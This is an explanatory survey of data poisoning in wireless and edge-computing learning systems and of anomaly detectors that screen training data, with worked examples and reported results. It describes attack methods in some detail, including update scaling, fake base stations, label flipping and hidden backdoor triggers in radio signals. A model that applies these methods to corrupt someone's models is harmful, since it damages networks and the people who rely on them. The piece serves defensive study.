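# Anomaly detection against poisoned training data in wireless and edge-computing learning systems

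## How does poisoned data get into wireless and edge learning, and what is an anomaly detector?

Mobile networks and the devices on them increasingly rely on models that learn from data. These models may predict how much traffic a cell will carry in the next hour, recognise the type of signal a receiver has picked up, or guess whether a radio channel is free. Some of this work happens in distant data centres, and some happens on or near the devices that produce the data, which is called edge computing. In both cases, the training data come from many base stations, sensors and phones, and nobody controls all of them.

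Data poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to damage or steer the model. A clean sample is one that no attacker has touched, even if it looks unusual. One common defence, usually called data sanitization, assumes that poisoned samples look unusual. An anomaly detector scores each item by how unusual it is, and whoever runs the training removes the highest-scoring items before training the model. How well this can work depends on where the poison enters, what the attacker wants to achieve, and how unusual clean radio data already are.

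### Three ways of training and their weak points

In the simplest arrangement a server collects everybody's raw data and trains one model on the lot. *Breaking Boundaries* (2023), a study of wireless traffic forecasting, concentrates on this arrangement because it is so widespread in practice. Base stations send their traffic histories to a common server, and an attacker who controls one of the stations can upload false histories. Zheng and Li, in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, write the attacker's problem as two nested optimisations:

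$$\max_{\delta_x,\,\delta_y}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(f_{\hat\theta}(x)-y\right)^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(f_{\theta}(x+\delta_x)-(y+\delta_y)\right)^2$$

Here *x* is a stretch of past traffic, *y* is the traffic that followed, and the two δ terms are the attacker's changes. The right-hand part is the server's normal training, run on the tampered numbers. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, to make the resulting model as wrong as possible about the true numbers. *D* contains only the attacker's own records, because Zheng and Li assume that a malicious base station cannot see anyone else's. By default, they cap each change at 20% of the difference between that station's highest and lowest traffic.

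Open RAN, a mobile network design with open interfaces, gives attackers more ways to insert false data. In this design, software applications control base stations using the measurements the stations report. Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, note that the management layer usually trains the models because it has a view of the whole network. It receives data from several vendors' equipment and through third-party software. Their list of threats includes false performance measurements, botnets of hijacked phones that send false reports, and malicious applications. Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, describe two routes for the false measurements. An attacker can alter reports in transit on the E2 interface, which links the base station's units to the network's controller, or take over one of those units and make it send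 false reports. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) attributes the opportunity for altered samples to enter Open RAN datasets to the huge amount of data involved.

The data may also be poisoned before the network operator is involved. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors as places where poison enters. Wireless researchers have few shared datasets (Mayhoub and colleagues say that no large public Open RAN dataset exists), so a tampered one could be widely used.

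Federated learning removes the pile of raw data. The devices that take part, known as clients, keep their data, and training runs in rounds. The server sends out the current model, each client trains it a little further on its own records, and each returns a model update, which is the change in the model's parameters. The server then combines the updates, in the plainest version by averaging:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^{t}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Delta\theta_k^{t}$$

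Federated learning protects privacy by keeping training data on the clients, but this leaves the server with no samples to inspect. A malicious client can train on poisoned data, or it can skip the data and write a harmful update directly, which researchers call model poisoning. Plain averaging gives no protection against either attack. With 100 clients, one that multiplies its update by 100 shifts the average by the full size of its original update. It is also hard to run defences on the clients. Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, describe edge devices as unevenly protected and short of the memory, computing power and energy that heavy security measures need.

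An attacker may not have to break into a client. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* that genuine base stations are hard to compromise and that it is cheaper to imitate one with open-source software. The fake stations join the training, receive the shared model each round and send back updates that push it towards a bad model chosen by the attacker. The attack assumes that the operator lets an unfamiliar base station take part, which is a fairly strong assumption.

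In the remaining arrangement, a device learns by itself from the signals its antenna picks up. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulates a transmitter that shares a channel with other traffic. Each time slot starts with a short sensing period. A neural network uses recent measurements to predict whether the channel is idle, and the device transmits if the prediction is idle. The device occasionally retrains the network on newer measurements. The attacker makes the device record false measurements by transmitting a short burst during the sensing period, since there is no file to edit or interface to spoof.

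Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* that a radio attacker can only add a signal to whatever else is in the air, receives signals at a different location from the victim, and cannot read the victim's decisions directly. The attacker therefore has incomplete information, but so does a lone device, which has no neighbours' reports to compare with its own.

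### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker can touch

Untargeted poisoning, such as the attacks by Zheng and Li, is meant to make a model perform worse overall. On real traffic records from Telecom Italia, their attacks raised the mean squared error of four prediction set-ups by between just over 50% and what Zheng and Li call "almost an arbitrary level". Tampered histories can do limited harm under a 20% cap, whereas model updates have no natural limit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that this kind of poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, although the model has already been damaged by then.

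Label flipping changes the labels in the training data but not the measurements. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes an attack by Singha and colleagues on a system that recognises human activities from millimetre-wave radar echoes. They flipped labels at random, between quite different activities, or between activities with similar movement paths. The last variant was the covert one. A radio attacker can sometimes flip a label without access to the dataset. Sagduyu and colleagues explained in 2021 that if a device labels its past transmissions by whether the receiver acknowledged them, an attacker can jam a data transmission that would have succeeded, and the device will then label it a failure.

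In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the signals and leaves the labels correct. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) cites an attack on a modulation classifier, a model that recognises how a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave. The attackers hid a faint pattern in the signal's frequency content, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that also change labels, according to NIST, but the attacker does not need control over the labelling.

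That hidden pattern was also a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. (An attack can be both "clean-label" and a "backdoor", because the first term describes what the attacker alters and the second describes the result.) In *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker has access to the training data but not the model. The attacker adds triggers to some samples and gives them the label of a target class. The trigger shifts the signal's phase slightly without changing its amplitude. The attacker has to balance making the model misread signals that carry the trigger against keeping its accuracy on clean ones nearly unchanged, so an operator who watches only the overall accuracy would notice little wrong.

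Salmi and Bogucka's attacker tampers with the signal before the dataset exists. A transmitter's power amplifier clips any part of a signal above a certain amplitude. The attacker finds samples within 10% of that limit and raises them just above it, so that the amplifier's own distortion becomes the trigger. In a simulation with eleven modulation schemes and a fairly clear signal, tampering with 5% of the transmitted symbols was enough to produce the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 95% of the time. Salmi and Bogucka justify the method by saying that a stored dataset is hard to access in a well-guarded system, but their attacker also changes the labels of the altered samples, which requires some way to access the labels.

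All of these attacks happen before or during training. Evasion attacks instead target the inputs to a finished model and leave the model itself unchanged. In radio, the two can be physically identical. The burst in the 2019 simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues is evasion if the device uses the measurement to decide whether to transmit now, and poisoning if the device retrains on it. Evasion cut the transmitter's throughput from 98.96% of the ideal to 3.13%. Poisoning cut it only to 87.27%, but that loss persists after the attacker stops transmitting, and the attacker has to transmit only during the sensing periods of the retraining phase. These figures come from one simulated scenario and an attack the researchers designed themselves, so the contrast between them is more informative than the exact values.

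Authors do not always distinguish poisoned training data from attacks on a system's inputs. Alimohammadi and colleagues use the term poisoning, but their experiment concerns false reports that reach a live control loop, which makes it an attack on inputs. If an operator stores those reports and later trains on them, however, they become poisoned training data.

### A score and a threshold

An anomaly detector consists of a rule that gives each item *x* a number *s*(*x*), its anomaly score, and a threshold τ. The detector flags *x* if *s*(*x*) > τ. An item may be a single training sample or a client's entire model update. The score can be simple. For example, Zheng and Li add up the jumps in traffic between neighbouring time points, because they expect real traffic to jump sharply only rarely.

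To see how people grade such a detector, take an invented dataset of 1,000 samples, of which 100 are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of clean items that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. So even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, more than a third of the items this detector flags are clean. Precision also changes with the base rate, which is the share of all items that are poisoned (10% here), while the other two rates don't necessarily change with it.

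Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 50 poisoned samples and 9 clean ones. The false-alarm rate falls to 1% and precision rises to about 85%, but half of the poisoned samples now go undetected. Accuracy is a poor guide to a detector's performance here, because the detector in the table classifies 935 of the 1,000 samples correctly, and one that never flags anything would still get 900 right.

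In the table, 20 of the 875 samples left after the clean-up (2.3%) are still poisoned. That may well be good enough against an untargeted attack. It is unclear whether that share could still plant a backdoor, because Salmi and Bogucka tested nothing below 5%.

Filling in such a table requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Researchers know because they poisoned the samples themselves. An operator with a suspicious dataset sees only the bottom row and has to choose the threshold without knowing which of the samples that pass are poisoned.

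### The assumption underneath

Anomaly detection relies on the premise that poisoned samples, as NIST puts it, "are typically different than regular training samples". But a sample is poisonous because of its effect on the model, and it can have that effect without looking unusual. Looking for unusual samples is therefore useful only as long as the poisoned ones are also unusual.

Clean data can be unusual. A cell next to a stadium produces numbers on the night of a concert that it produces on no other night. Mayhoub and colleagues note that real traffic data contain few examples of events such as sudden latency spikes, so a detector that learns what is normal from such data will tend to flag such events when they occur. Deleting these examples does more harm than their small number suggests, because a model could have learned from them how to cope with an emergency. Even in ordinary operation,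 equipment from two vendors may report the same quantity under different definitions and at different intervals. In federated learning, the clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client, as traffic does between a business district and a suburb, so an honest client in an unusual place sends unusual updates.

Poisoned data can also look ordinary. Zhao and colleagues treat it as a normal step in an attack to craft samples that blend in with the clean ones and evade anomaly detection. Zhang and colleagues dismiss a crude earlier method that inflated its updates by a factor such as a million, because any server could spot and discard them. They say that a server cannot tell their own fake updates from honest ones, but their published rule does not guarantee this. It has no term that keeps a fake update close to the honest ones, and it strengthens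 the attack whenever the fake model has moved further from the shared one.

Radio data put more strain on the premise than most data do, and a little signal arithmetic shows why. In slightly simplified form, the signal that arrives at a receiver is

$$x[n]=e^{j\theta}\sum_{l}h[l]\,\tilde{s}[n-l]+w[n]$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is what left the transmitter's amplifier, the numbers $h[l]$ describe the echoes that reach the receiver along different paths, θ is a phase offset that rotates the whole signal, and *w* is noise. The echoes strengthen and weaken one another, which is what engineers call fading, and the pattern changes whenever a phone, or a lorry in front of it, moves. So two clean recordings of the same transmission can differ a good deal. A backdoor trigger made of a small phase shift has to stand out against a channel that rotates phases anyway. The amplifier trigger has to stand out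 against clipping that clean signals undergo as well. And the recordings in the simulation by Salmi and Bogucka go down to a signal-to-noise ratio of −8 decibels, at which the noise carries about six times the power of the signal.

Network measurements also fluctuate, and Mayhoub and colleagues list interference, mobility and measurement error among the causes. They add that models trained on past traffic quickly become outdated as new services change the load. A detector's model of normal data becomes outdated for the same reason. If its owner keeps updating that model with recent data, an attacker with access to that data can influence what the detector treats as normal.

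People cannot easily spot poisoned data that statistical checks miss. The first backdoor against an image classifier, from 2017, used a small patch in the corner of some pictures, and a patient person looking through the training set would have had a fair chance of noticing it. Radio recordings are harder to inspect because they usually come as I/Q samples, long lists of number pairs that capture a signal's amplitude and phase over time. An engineer can plot them, but a rotation of a few degrees added by an attacker looks like the rotations that the radio channel often causes.

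## How do detectors screen samples before training?

Screening before training works only as well as the rule that scores the samples. Most scoring rules measure each sample's distance from the middle of the data or from its nearest neighbors. Researchers developed these rules on spam filters and image classifiers, and they work less well on mobile traffic.

### Distance to the centre and to the neighbours

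The sphere defence keeps the samples that lie close to the average of their class. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, define it for data with two labels, such as spam and ordinary email. The average of all samples with label *y* is that class's centroid, $\mu_y$. The anomaly score of a sample is its distance from the centroid of its own class:

$$s(x,y)=\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2$$

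The defender discards every sample whose score exceeds a chosen radius. Another rule, the slab defence, measures how far a sample lies from its class centroid only along the line joining the two centroids, because differences in that direction matter most for telling the classes apart.

Both rules need a centroid, and if the defender computes it from untrusted data, the poisoned samples pull it towards themselves. Steinhardt and colleagues studied this effect on a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens. They calculated that if the defender knew the true centroids, no attack could raise the error above about 7%, even with 30% poisoned data added. But when the defender had to estimate the centroids from the poisoned dataset, an attack aimed at the filter raised the error to 40%.

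A centroid also describes some datasets badly. If half the cells in a city are quiet and half are busy, the average lies between the two groups, where there may be no real cell. Nearest-neighbour screening avoids this problem by checking whether a sample is close to other samples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, score each sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest other sample. A clean sample from a busy cell has other busy samples near it, so it gets a low score however far it is from the overall average. The defender then deletes a fixed share, for example the highest-scoring 5% of each class. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it by putting several poisoned samples close together, so that they serve as one another's neighbours.

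Distance from class centroids and disagreement with neighbouring samples are old screening criteria, but they remain the usual starting point. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* lists both among the standard poison filters, although its experiment tested a different defence, on small photographs.

### A filter fitted on trusted data

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, start from the observation that an organisation cannot check all of its training data by hand but can probably check a little of it. Their filter learns what is normal from that small trusted set:

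1. Split the trusted samples by label.
2. Within each class, compute an outlier score for every trusted sample, for example its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted sample.
3. Set the class's threshold at a high percentile of those scores, such as the 99th.
4. Score each new, untrusted sample against the trusted samples that have the same label, and delete it if it exceeds the threshold.

Step 3 sets the false-alarm rate in advance. If new clean data resemble the trusted data, a threshold at the 99th percentile will remove about 1% of them, whether or not anyone is attacking. Step 4 counts only trusted samples as neighbours, so poisoned samples can't evade detection by clustering together, as they can in ordinary nearest-neighbour screening.

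Paudice and colleagues tested the filter against an attack known as optimal poisoning. The attacker knows the training data and the learning method, adds some samples, and moves each one step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's error most. The attack doesn't require samples to stay near the real data. In a small demonstration with 50 clean samples and two features, a single added point moved outwards to the edge of the permitted region, where it was both most damaging and most conspicuous. This would be expected with a linear classifier, because a mislabelled point can pull harder on the boundary the further away it is.

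The main experiments used two standard datasets. One was Spambase, with each email converted to 54 yes-or-no entries for particular words and characters. The other contained handwritten ones and sevens, which the classifier had to tell apart. The attacker added poisoned samples equal to 5–20% of the clean training set. The table gives the share of test samples the classifier got wrong, with and without a fifth-nearest-neighbour filter at the 99th percentile.

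| Poison added | Spam, no filter | Spam, filter | Digits, no filter | Digits, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2% | 11.4% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 21.0% | 7.0% |
| 15% | 18.5% | 11.4% | 29.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 39.1% | 7.0% |

On the emails, the error with the filter was the same at every level of poisoning, which suggests that the filter removed all or nearly all of the poison. On the digits, the error roughly doubled once the attack began and then stayed flat, so some poison probably got through, though far too little to do the damage seen without a filter. The filter did little harm on clean data in either case. A stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, raised the error on clean digits to 4.4%.

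Paudice and colleagues compared five scoring rules and found that their ranking depended on the dataset. A rule that measures how densely other samples surround a given sample ranked best on the email data and worst on the digit data, probably because density is hard to estimate when every sample has 784 features. Another rule, which compares each sample with only 20 randomly drawn trusted samples, did almost as well on both datasets as searching the full trusted set. It also needs much less computation, which would matter on an edge device with limited computing power.

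Label flipping was harder to catch. A real spam email relabelled as good still has realistic contents, and since the two kinds of email share many words, it may not stand out among the good ones. Without a filter, flipping labels at random was the weaker attack on the emails. At 20% poison, it raised the error to 18.0%, against 19.5% for the optimised attack. Once Paudice and colleagues applied the 20-sample filter, random flipping became the stronger attack, with an error of 14.9% against 11.6%. Flipping the labels that would hurt the classifier most also largely got past the filter on the emails. The filter worked better against this attack on the digits, perhaps because a seven labelled as a one looks more out of place.

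The trusted data in these experiments were less scarce than the idea suggests. Paudice and colleagues used 200 trusted emails to protect a training set of 200, and 800 trusted digits to protect a training set of 800. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it alone, but the paper does not report how well that would have worked. The results show that the filter can recognise extreme poison when the trusted data represent normal data well. The experiments did not test a trusted set a hundredth of the size of the training set, which would be closer to what a network operator would face.

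### From labelled samples to traffic records

A traffic forecaster learns to predict a number, so its samples have no classes. The slab defence needs the centroids of two classes, so it cannot be applied, and a detector cannot compare a sample only with others that share its label. The sphere defence can still be used in a cruder form, with a single centroid for the whole dataset.

Researchers on regression (models that predict numbers) had already moved away from these filters. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) dismisses both the sphere and the slab because their inventors had found that both fail on a dataset of film reviews. It treats Trim as the state of the art. Trim fits a model to part of the suspect data, measures the model's prediction error on each sample, refits it on the samples with the smallest errors, and repeats this until the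 result settles. The samples that fit best at the end become the cleaned dataset. In effect, the forecasting model acts as the anomaly detector, and its prediction error is the anomaly score.

Zheng and Li (2022) used a simpler method, a score computed directly from the traffic numbers. Their data came from a public release by Telecom Italia. *A multi-source dataset of urban life in the city of Milan* (Barlacchi, De Nadai and colleagues, 2015) describes the release in detail. It counts text messages, calls and internet connections in ten-minute slots for the city of Milan and the province of Trentino, from 1 November 2013 to 1 January 2014. Telecom Italia divided all the counts by an undisclosed constant to hide the true volumes.

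Barlacchi and colleagues laid a grid over each area and divided every station's activity among the squares its coverage overlapped, so the release does not give figures for individual base stations. Zheng and Li treat each square, or cell, as one base station, which is convenient but makes their "clients" partly blends of neighbouring stations. Both papers give the Milan grid as 1,000 squares. This seems to be a misprint, since *Graph neural network-based cell switching for energy optimization in ultra-dense heterogeneous networks*, which uses the same data, gives 10,000, and the dataset's numbering runs to 100 by 100.

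Zheng and Li drew 100 cells at random from each area and made 20 of them malicious. Each malicious cell altered its own training records within the 20% cap. The server trained on the records of all 100 cells. Zheng and Li kept the last seven days untouched to test the forecasts.

### Adjacent distance

Zheng and Li call their score, the sum of the jumps between neighbouring time points, the adjacent distance:

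$$s(x,y)=\lvert y-x[0]\rvert+\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\lvert x[j]-x[j+1]\rvert$$

Here *y* is the value to be predicted, and *x*[0] to *x*[*J*] are the values immediately before it, most recent first.

Suppose a quiet cell reports 100, 104, 101 and 106. The steps between values are 4, 3 and 5, so the adjacent distance, which is the score, is 12. An attacker then alternately adds and subtracts 20, which gives 120, 84, 121 and 86. The mean is still 102.75, but the steps are now 36, 37 and 35, and the score is 108. A clean window from a busy cell, with values of 300, 304, 301 and 306, scores 12, the same as the clean window from the quiet cell. For comparison, the last column gives the score that the sphere defence would assign if the whole dataset averaged 200 at every time point.

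| Window | Values | Adjacent distance | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, quiet cell | 100, 104, 101, 106 | 12 | 195 |
| Poisoned, quiet cell | 120, 84, 121, 86 | 108 | 198 |
| Clean, busy cell | 300, 304, 301, 306 | 12 | 206 |

The poisoning barely changes the distance from the centre, because that distance mostly reflects how busy the cell is. A radius small enough to exclude the poisoned window would also exclude the busy cell. Moving the centre doesn't help much. Even if it lay on the quiet cell's clean window, the poisoned window would be 40 away and the busy cell 400. Adjacent distance depends on the zigzag, not the overall level.

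The attack adjusts each value separately to do the most damage, limited only by a cap on each change, so the poisoned values can zigzag. In Zheng and Li's plots, clean and poisoned samples overlapped heavily in their distances from the centre, but most poisoned samples had clearly larger adjacent distances than the clean ones.

Some of this jumpiness may come from how they set up the attack. Their algorithm changes each window separately, although the same traffic reading appears in several windows, as the target of one and as part of the history of later ones. Taken literally, the algorithm lets a malicious cell report several different values for the same reading. If the server collected plain traffic histories and cut them into windows itself, the attacker would have to choose one false value per reading, and the resulting poison might be smoother.

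The score also cannot detect a constant shift. Adding 20 to every value in the quiet cell's window gives 120, 124, 121 and 126, which still scores 12. Such a shift may do little harm to a forecaster, since the next value still resembles the last. The score also grows with traffic volume. A cell with ten times the traffic of the quiet one might report 1,000, 1,040, 1,010 and 1,060, which is normal for its size but scores 120, more than the poisoned window. The server would have to rescale each cell's traffic to a common range to compare the scores fairly.

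### What the filters did to the forecasts

Zheng and Li judged each filter by the forecasting error that remained after training. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) on the test week for their LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

| Data | No attack | Poisoned, no defence | Sphere defence | Adjacent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.339 |
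| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.090 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.239 | 0.137 |
| Trentino, texts | 2.008 | 3.596 | 6.187 | 2.432 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 2.618 | 1.537 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 8.812 | 3.107 |

The sphere defence did worse than no defence on five of the six datasets. It deleted many clean samples, presumably including the busiest cells, and left much of the poisoned data in place. Zheng and Li also tried adding random noise to the training data as a defence, but this made little difference on most of the datasets.

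Adjacent distance did much better. On the three Milan datasets and on Trentino's texts, it undid between 73% and 92% of the damage. On Trentino's internet traffic, the filtered model beat the model trained without any attack. Zheng and Li suspect that those records already contained outliers and that deleting them helped. That is plausible, but it makes the other results harder to interpret, because they report no run of the filter on unpoisoned data. Without one, readers can't tell how much of each improvement came from removing poison rather than clean outliers.

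On Trentino's calls, the filter raised the mean squared error by 35%, from 1.140 with no defence to 1.537. The mean absolute error hardly changed (0.530 without the filter, 0.537 with it). Mean squared error weights large misses much more heavily, so the filtered model was about as good as the unfiltered one in a typical hour or slot but much worse on a few occasions. Zheng and Li do not explain this result, but it is what one would see if the filter had deleted genuine surges from the training data and left the model unprepared for later ones.

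The timing of the test week may have made this worse. If Zheng and Li used the full period covered by the dataset, they tested on the last week of December, which includes New Year's Eve, when people call and text far more than usual. A filter that deletes the most variable windows from November and December would leave the model with fewer training examples of such sharp changes. This explanation is a guess, and confirming it would require a count of the deleted samples.

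Zheng and Li report only errors and plots of the scores for the two filters, with no detection or false-alarm rates. A lower error shows that the filter helped on balance, and it is arguably what an operator cares about most. But it does not show which samples the filter removed, or whether the filter would remove the same kind of sample in a different city.

### How much to delete

The threshold in this method is the assumed share of malicious clients. If that share is 20%, the server deletes the 20% of samples with the largest adjacent distances. In the experiments, the assumed share was always correct. When Zheng and Li varied the number of malicious cells in Milan, they changed the share of deleted samples to match, and the error stayed low as long as the number of malicious cells was moderate.

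A correct guess ties the two kinds of mistake together. Suppose there are *N* samples, *M* of them are poisoned, and the server deletes exactly *M*. If it catches *T* poisoned samples, then *M* − *T* poisoned ones escape. The server has still deleted *M* samples in all, so the other *M* − *T* must be clean. Each poisoned sample that the filter misses therefore costs exactly one clean sample, and precision equals the detection rate. With a base rate *b* and a detection rate *r*, the false-alarm rate follows directly:

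$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{b\,(1-r)}{1-b}$$

If 2,000 of 10,000 samples are poisoned and the server removes 1,600 poisoned samples and 400 clean ones, the detection rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is 5%, or 400 of the 8,000 clean samples. Of the 8,000 samples that remain for training, 400 (5%) are poisoned.

Deleting a fixed number of samples works poorly if the server misjudges how many are poisoned. If it deletes 2,000 of 10,000 samples when nobody is attacking, it loses a fifth of its clean data, specifically the samples with the most movement. If 3,000 samples are poisoned and it deletes 2,000, at least 1,000 poisoned samples remain, an eighth of the training set, even if the detector ranks every poisoned sample as more suspicious than every clean one. Paudice and colleagues criticised an earlier defence for requiring the number of poisoned samples, which defenders don't know in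 practice, and warned that a bad estimate does the most harm when there is no attack. Their percentile threshold doesn't require this number, but it needs trusted data. Zheng and Li's method needs no trusted data, but it requires knowing how many clients are malicious.

### Later tests on traffic data

*Breaking Boundaries* (2023) also uses Milan call records from 100 cells but, unlike the earlier study, counts the detector's mistakes. It replaces the hand-made score with a neural network trained on equal numbers of clean and tampered windows. Each window holds the values from one hour, two hours and 24 hours before the forecast. The detector flagged 39.07% of the clean windows, even though the test favoured it by using the same kind of tampering as the training data.

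The paper attributes this to natural variation in the data. After all traffic was scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average standard deviation was 0.26, nearly as large as the 0.3 by which the attacker could change a value at most in the main tests. The detector did best when the attacker changed one or two of the three values, and worst when the attacker changed all three. In that case the window often just shifts to a new level, as in the example above where every value rose by 20.

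These false alarms did surprisingly little harm, because the system repairs flagged windows instead of deleting them. A second network estimates the values before tampering, and the ordinary forecaster uses the repaired window. On clean data, the error rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0190. *Breaking Boundaries* makes an unfair comparison when it claims to outperform Zheng and Li's method. Its own method kept 92% of the original performance on clean data, while theirs kept 72% with a model trained on poisoned data. *Breaking Boundaries* also alters the inputs of an already trained forecaster at test time, so the experiment shows how recognisable altered traffic is, but not how well the filter would protect a training run.

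Work in 2026 has turned to backdoors in forecasting models, mostly with road-traffic data. A poisoned record contains a short trigger pattern followed by the false continuation the attacker wants the model to forecast. *TimeGuard* (2026) tested existing defences against such attacks on the road-traffic dataset PEMS03 and found their results inconsistent. It identifies two causes. First, the attacker usually tampers with only some of the sensors, or channels, so scoring a whole window across all channels dilutes the evidence. Second, the model soon learns to predict the poisoned windows, so filters that look for a large training error miss them. Trim also relies on training error, so it may well have the same weakness.

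Overlapping windows further dilute the poison. If a model reads 12 time steps and predicts the next 12, a change to a single time step appears in 24 training windows. A filter that deletes windows must find most of those 24, even though only one value in each is wrong.

In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) present SafeTime, which screens records before training and accounts for both problems. It searches each channel for false continuations and relies little on the trigger. A forecaster trained to minimise squared error learns the average of what followed similar histories, so an attacker who wants to plant a false forecast must repeatedly make the values after the trigger differ, on average, from the natural ones. This repetition has to be in the data however well the attacker disguises the trigger.

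Repetition alone proves little, since rush hour happens every day. SafeTime therefore compares each suspicious moment with the same time of day on other days:

$$\Gamma_c=A_c(B,q)-\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(S_d(B),q)\right]$$

*B* is a set of moments when the data changed unusually for the time of day, and *q* is a candidate shape. $A_c(B,q)$ measures how closely, on average, channel *c* follows *q* at those moments. $S_d$ shifts each moment by a whole number of days, so the second term measures how closely the channel follows *q* at the same times on other days. A daily rush hour contributes to both terms and cancels out, while a planted pattern contributes mostly to the first.

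When SafeTime flags a channel, it rebuilds the suspicious values from the unflagged channels. This works if the channels resemble one another and the attacker controls only a minority of them. The channels in the road-traffic and electricity data were similar enough for this, with the other channels typically explaining at least 93% of the variation in a given channel.

SafeTime identified 99.8% of the attacked channels in tests of four published attacks on three road-traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one electricity dataset. For BackTime, the best-known of these attacks, Obioma and colleagues measured how much more often the attacker got the chosen forecast with the trigger than without it. SafeTime reduced that difference from 0.644 to 0.013 on average. The published attacks made detection easier than it might have been, because BackTime and at least one other attack insert the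 same shape every time and change only its height. Obioma and colleagues also tested attackers who vary the shape.

These figures may not hold for mobile networks. Neighbouring cells also share daily rhythms, but none of the five datasets comes from a mobile network, and SafeTime addresses a different kind of poison from the one in Zheng and Li's experiments. Their attackers changed individual values wherever it would hurt the forecast most, and did not try to teach the model a single false continuation. Such changes may leave no common shape for SafeTime to find, while a smooth planted pattern could easily pass the adjacent-distance filter. An operator worried about both attacks would probably need both filters, and would have to accept the false alarms of each.

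## Does screening protect the assignment of tasks to edge servers?

Edge computing can also require more than one filter. Devices with little computing power hand tasks such as video processing to nearby servers, and a learning system can decide which server gets which task. In *Poisoning Attacks against Communication and Computing Task Classification and Detection Techniques*, Salmi and Bogucka (2024) simulated such a system, poisoned it in two ways, and ended up using a separate detector for each. Service recovered almost completely in both cases, although one detector probably missed more than half of the poisoned data.

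### How the system sorts requests

Every request has a maximum delay, a maximum packet error rate (the share of data packets that may be faulty) and an amount of computing it needs. Salmi and Bogucka generated 1,000 requests from eight kinds of service and took the typical delay and error rate of each service from a 5G standard. Collision avoidance between vehicles, for example, allows a delay of 5 milliseconds and one bad packet in 10,000. Live streaming allows 300 milliseconds but only one bad packet in 100 million. The values for individual requests follow a bell curve around these typical values. The computing load is a random number between 200 and 5,000 billion operations, whatever the service.

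Eight servers, each with its own network link, cover all the combinations of high and low quality on the three requirements. To match requests to servers, the system rescales each requirement to run from 0 to 100, which turns a request into a point in three-dimensional space. It then works in rounds:

1. An algorithm called k-means sorts the known requests into *k* clusters. It starts from *k* random centres, assigns each request to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its requests, and repeats this until the centres barely move.
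2. When a new request arrives, the system looks up the nearest requests that already have a cluster and puts the new one in the cluster that most of them belong to.
3. At the end of the round, k-means runs again with the new requests included.

The vote in step 2 takes much less computation than rerunning k-means. But step 3 exposes the system to poisoning, because whatever an attacker sends in one round becomes data for the next clustering.

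A request counts as badly served if its server is too slow, too unreliable or too weak for it. Without an attack, 14 of the 1,000 requests were badly served, compared with 693 when the servers simply took turns.

### Scattered points and a false cluster

In the scattered attack, the poisoned requests lie in the gaps between real clusters, where a small difference decides which cluster a request joins. They stretch the clusters towards one another, so later requests get votes from the wrong neighbours. Salmi and Bogucka assumed that the attacker knows the clustering, but they placed 30% of the poisoned requests at random instead of in the gaps.

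In the false-cluster attack, the attacker impersonates a legitimate device and sends many similar requests, which form a group around a random point. K-means treats this group as another kind of service, which also changes how it clusters the real requests. In the simulation, the system crowded all the requests onto four servers.

Both attacks added as many requests as an average cluster contained. The added requests copied the arrival pattern of real traffic, so their timing did not reveal the attack. The table shows the damage as processing time relative to the system without an attack.

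| Situation | Badly served requests | Extra processing time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14 | – |
| Servers take turns, no attack | 693 | about 40 s |
| Scattered attack | 479 | 278 s |
| False cluster | 551 | 241 s |
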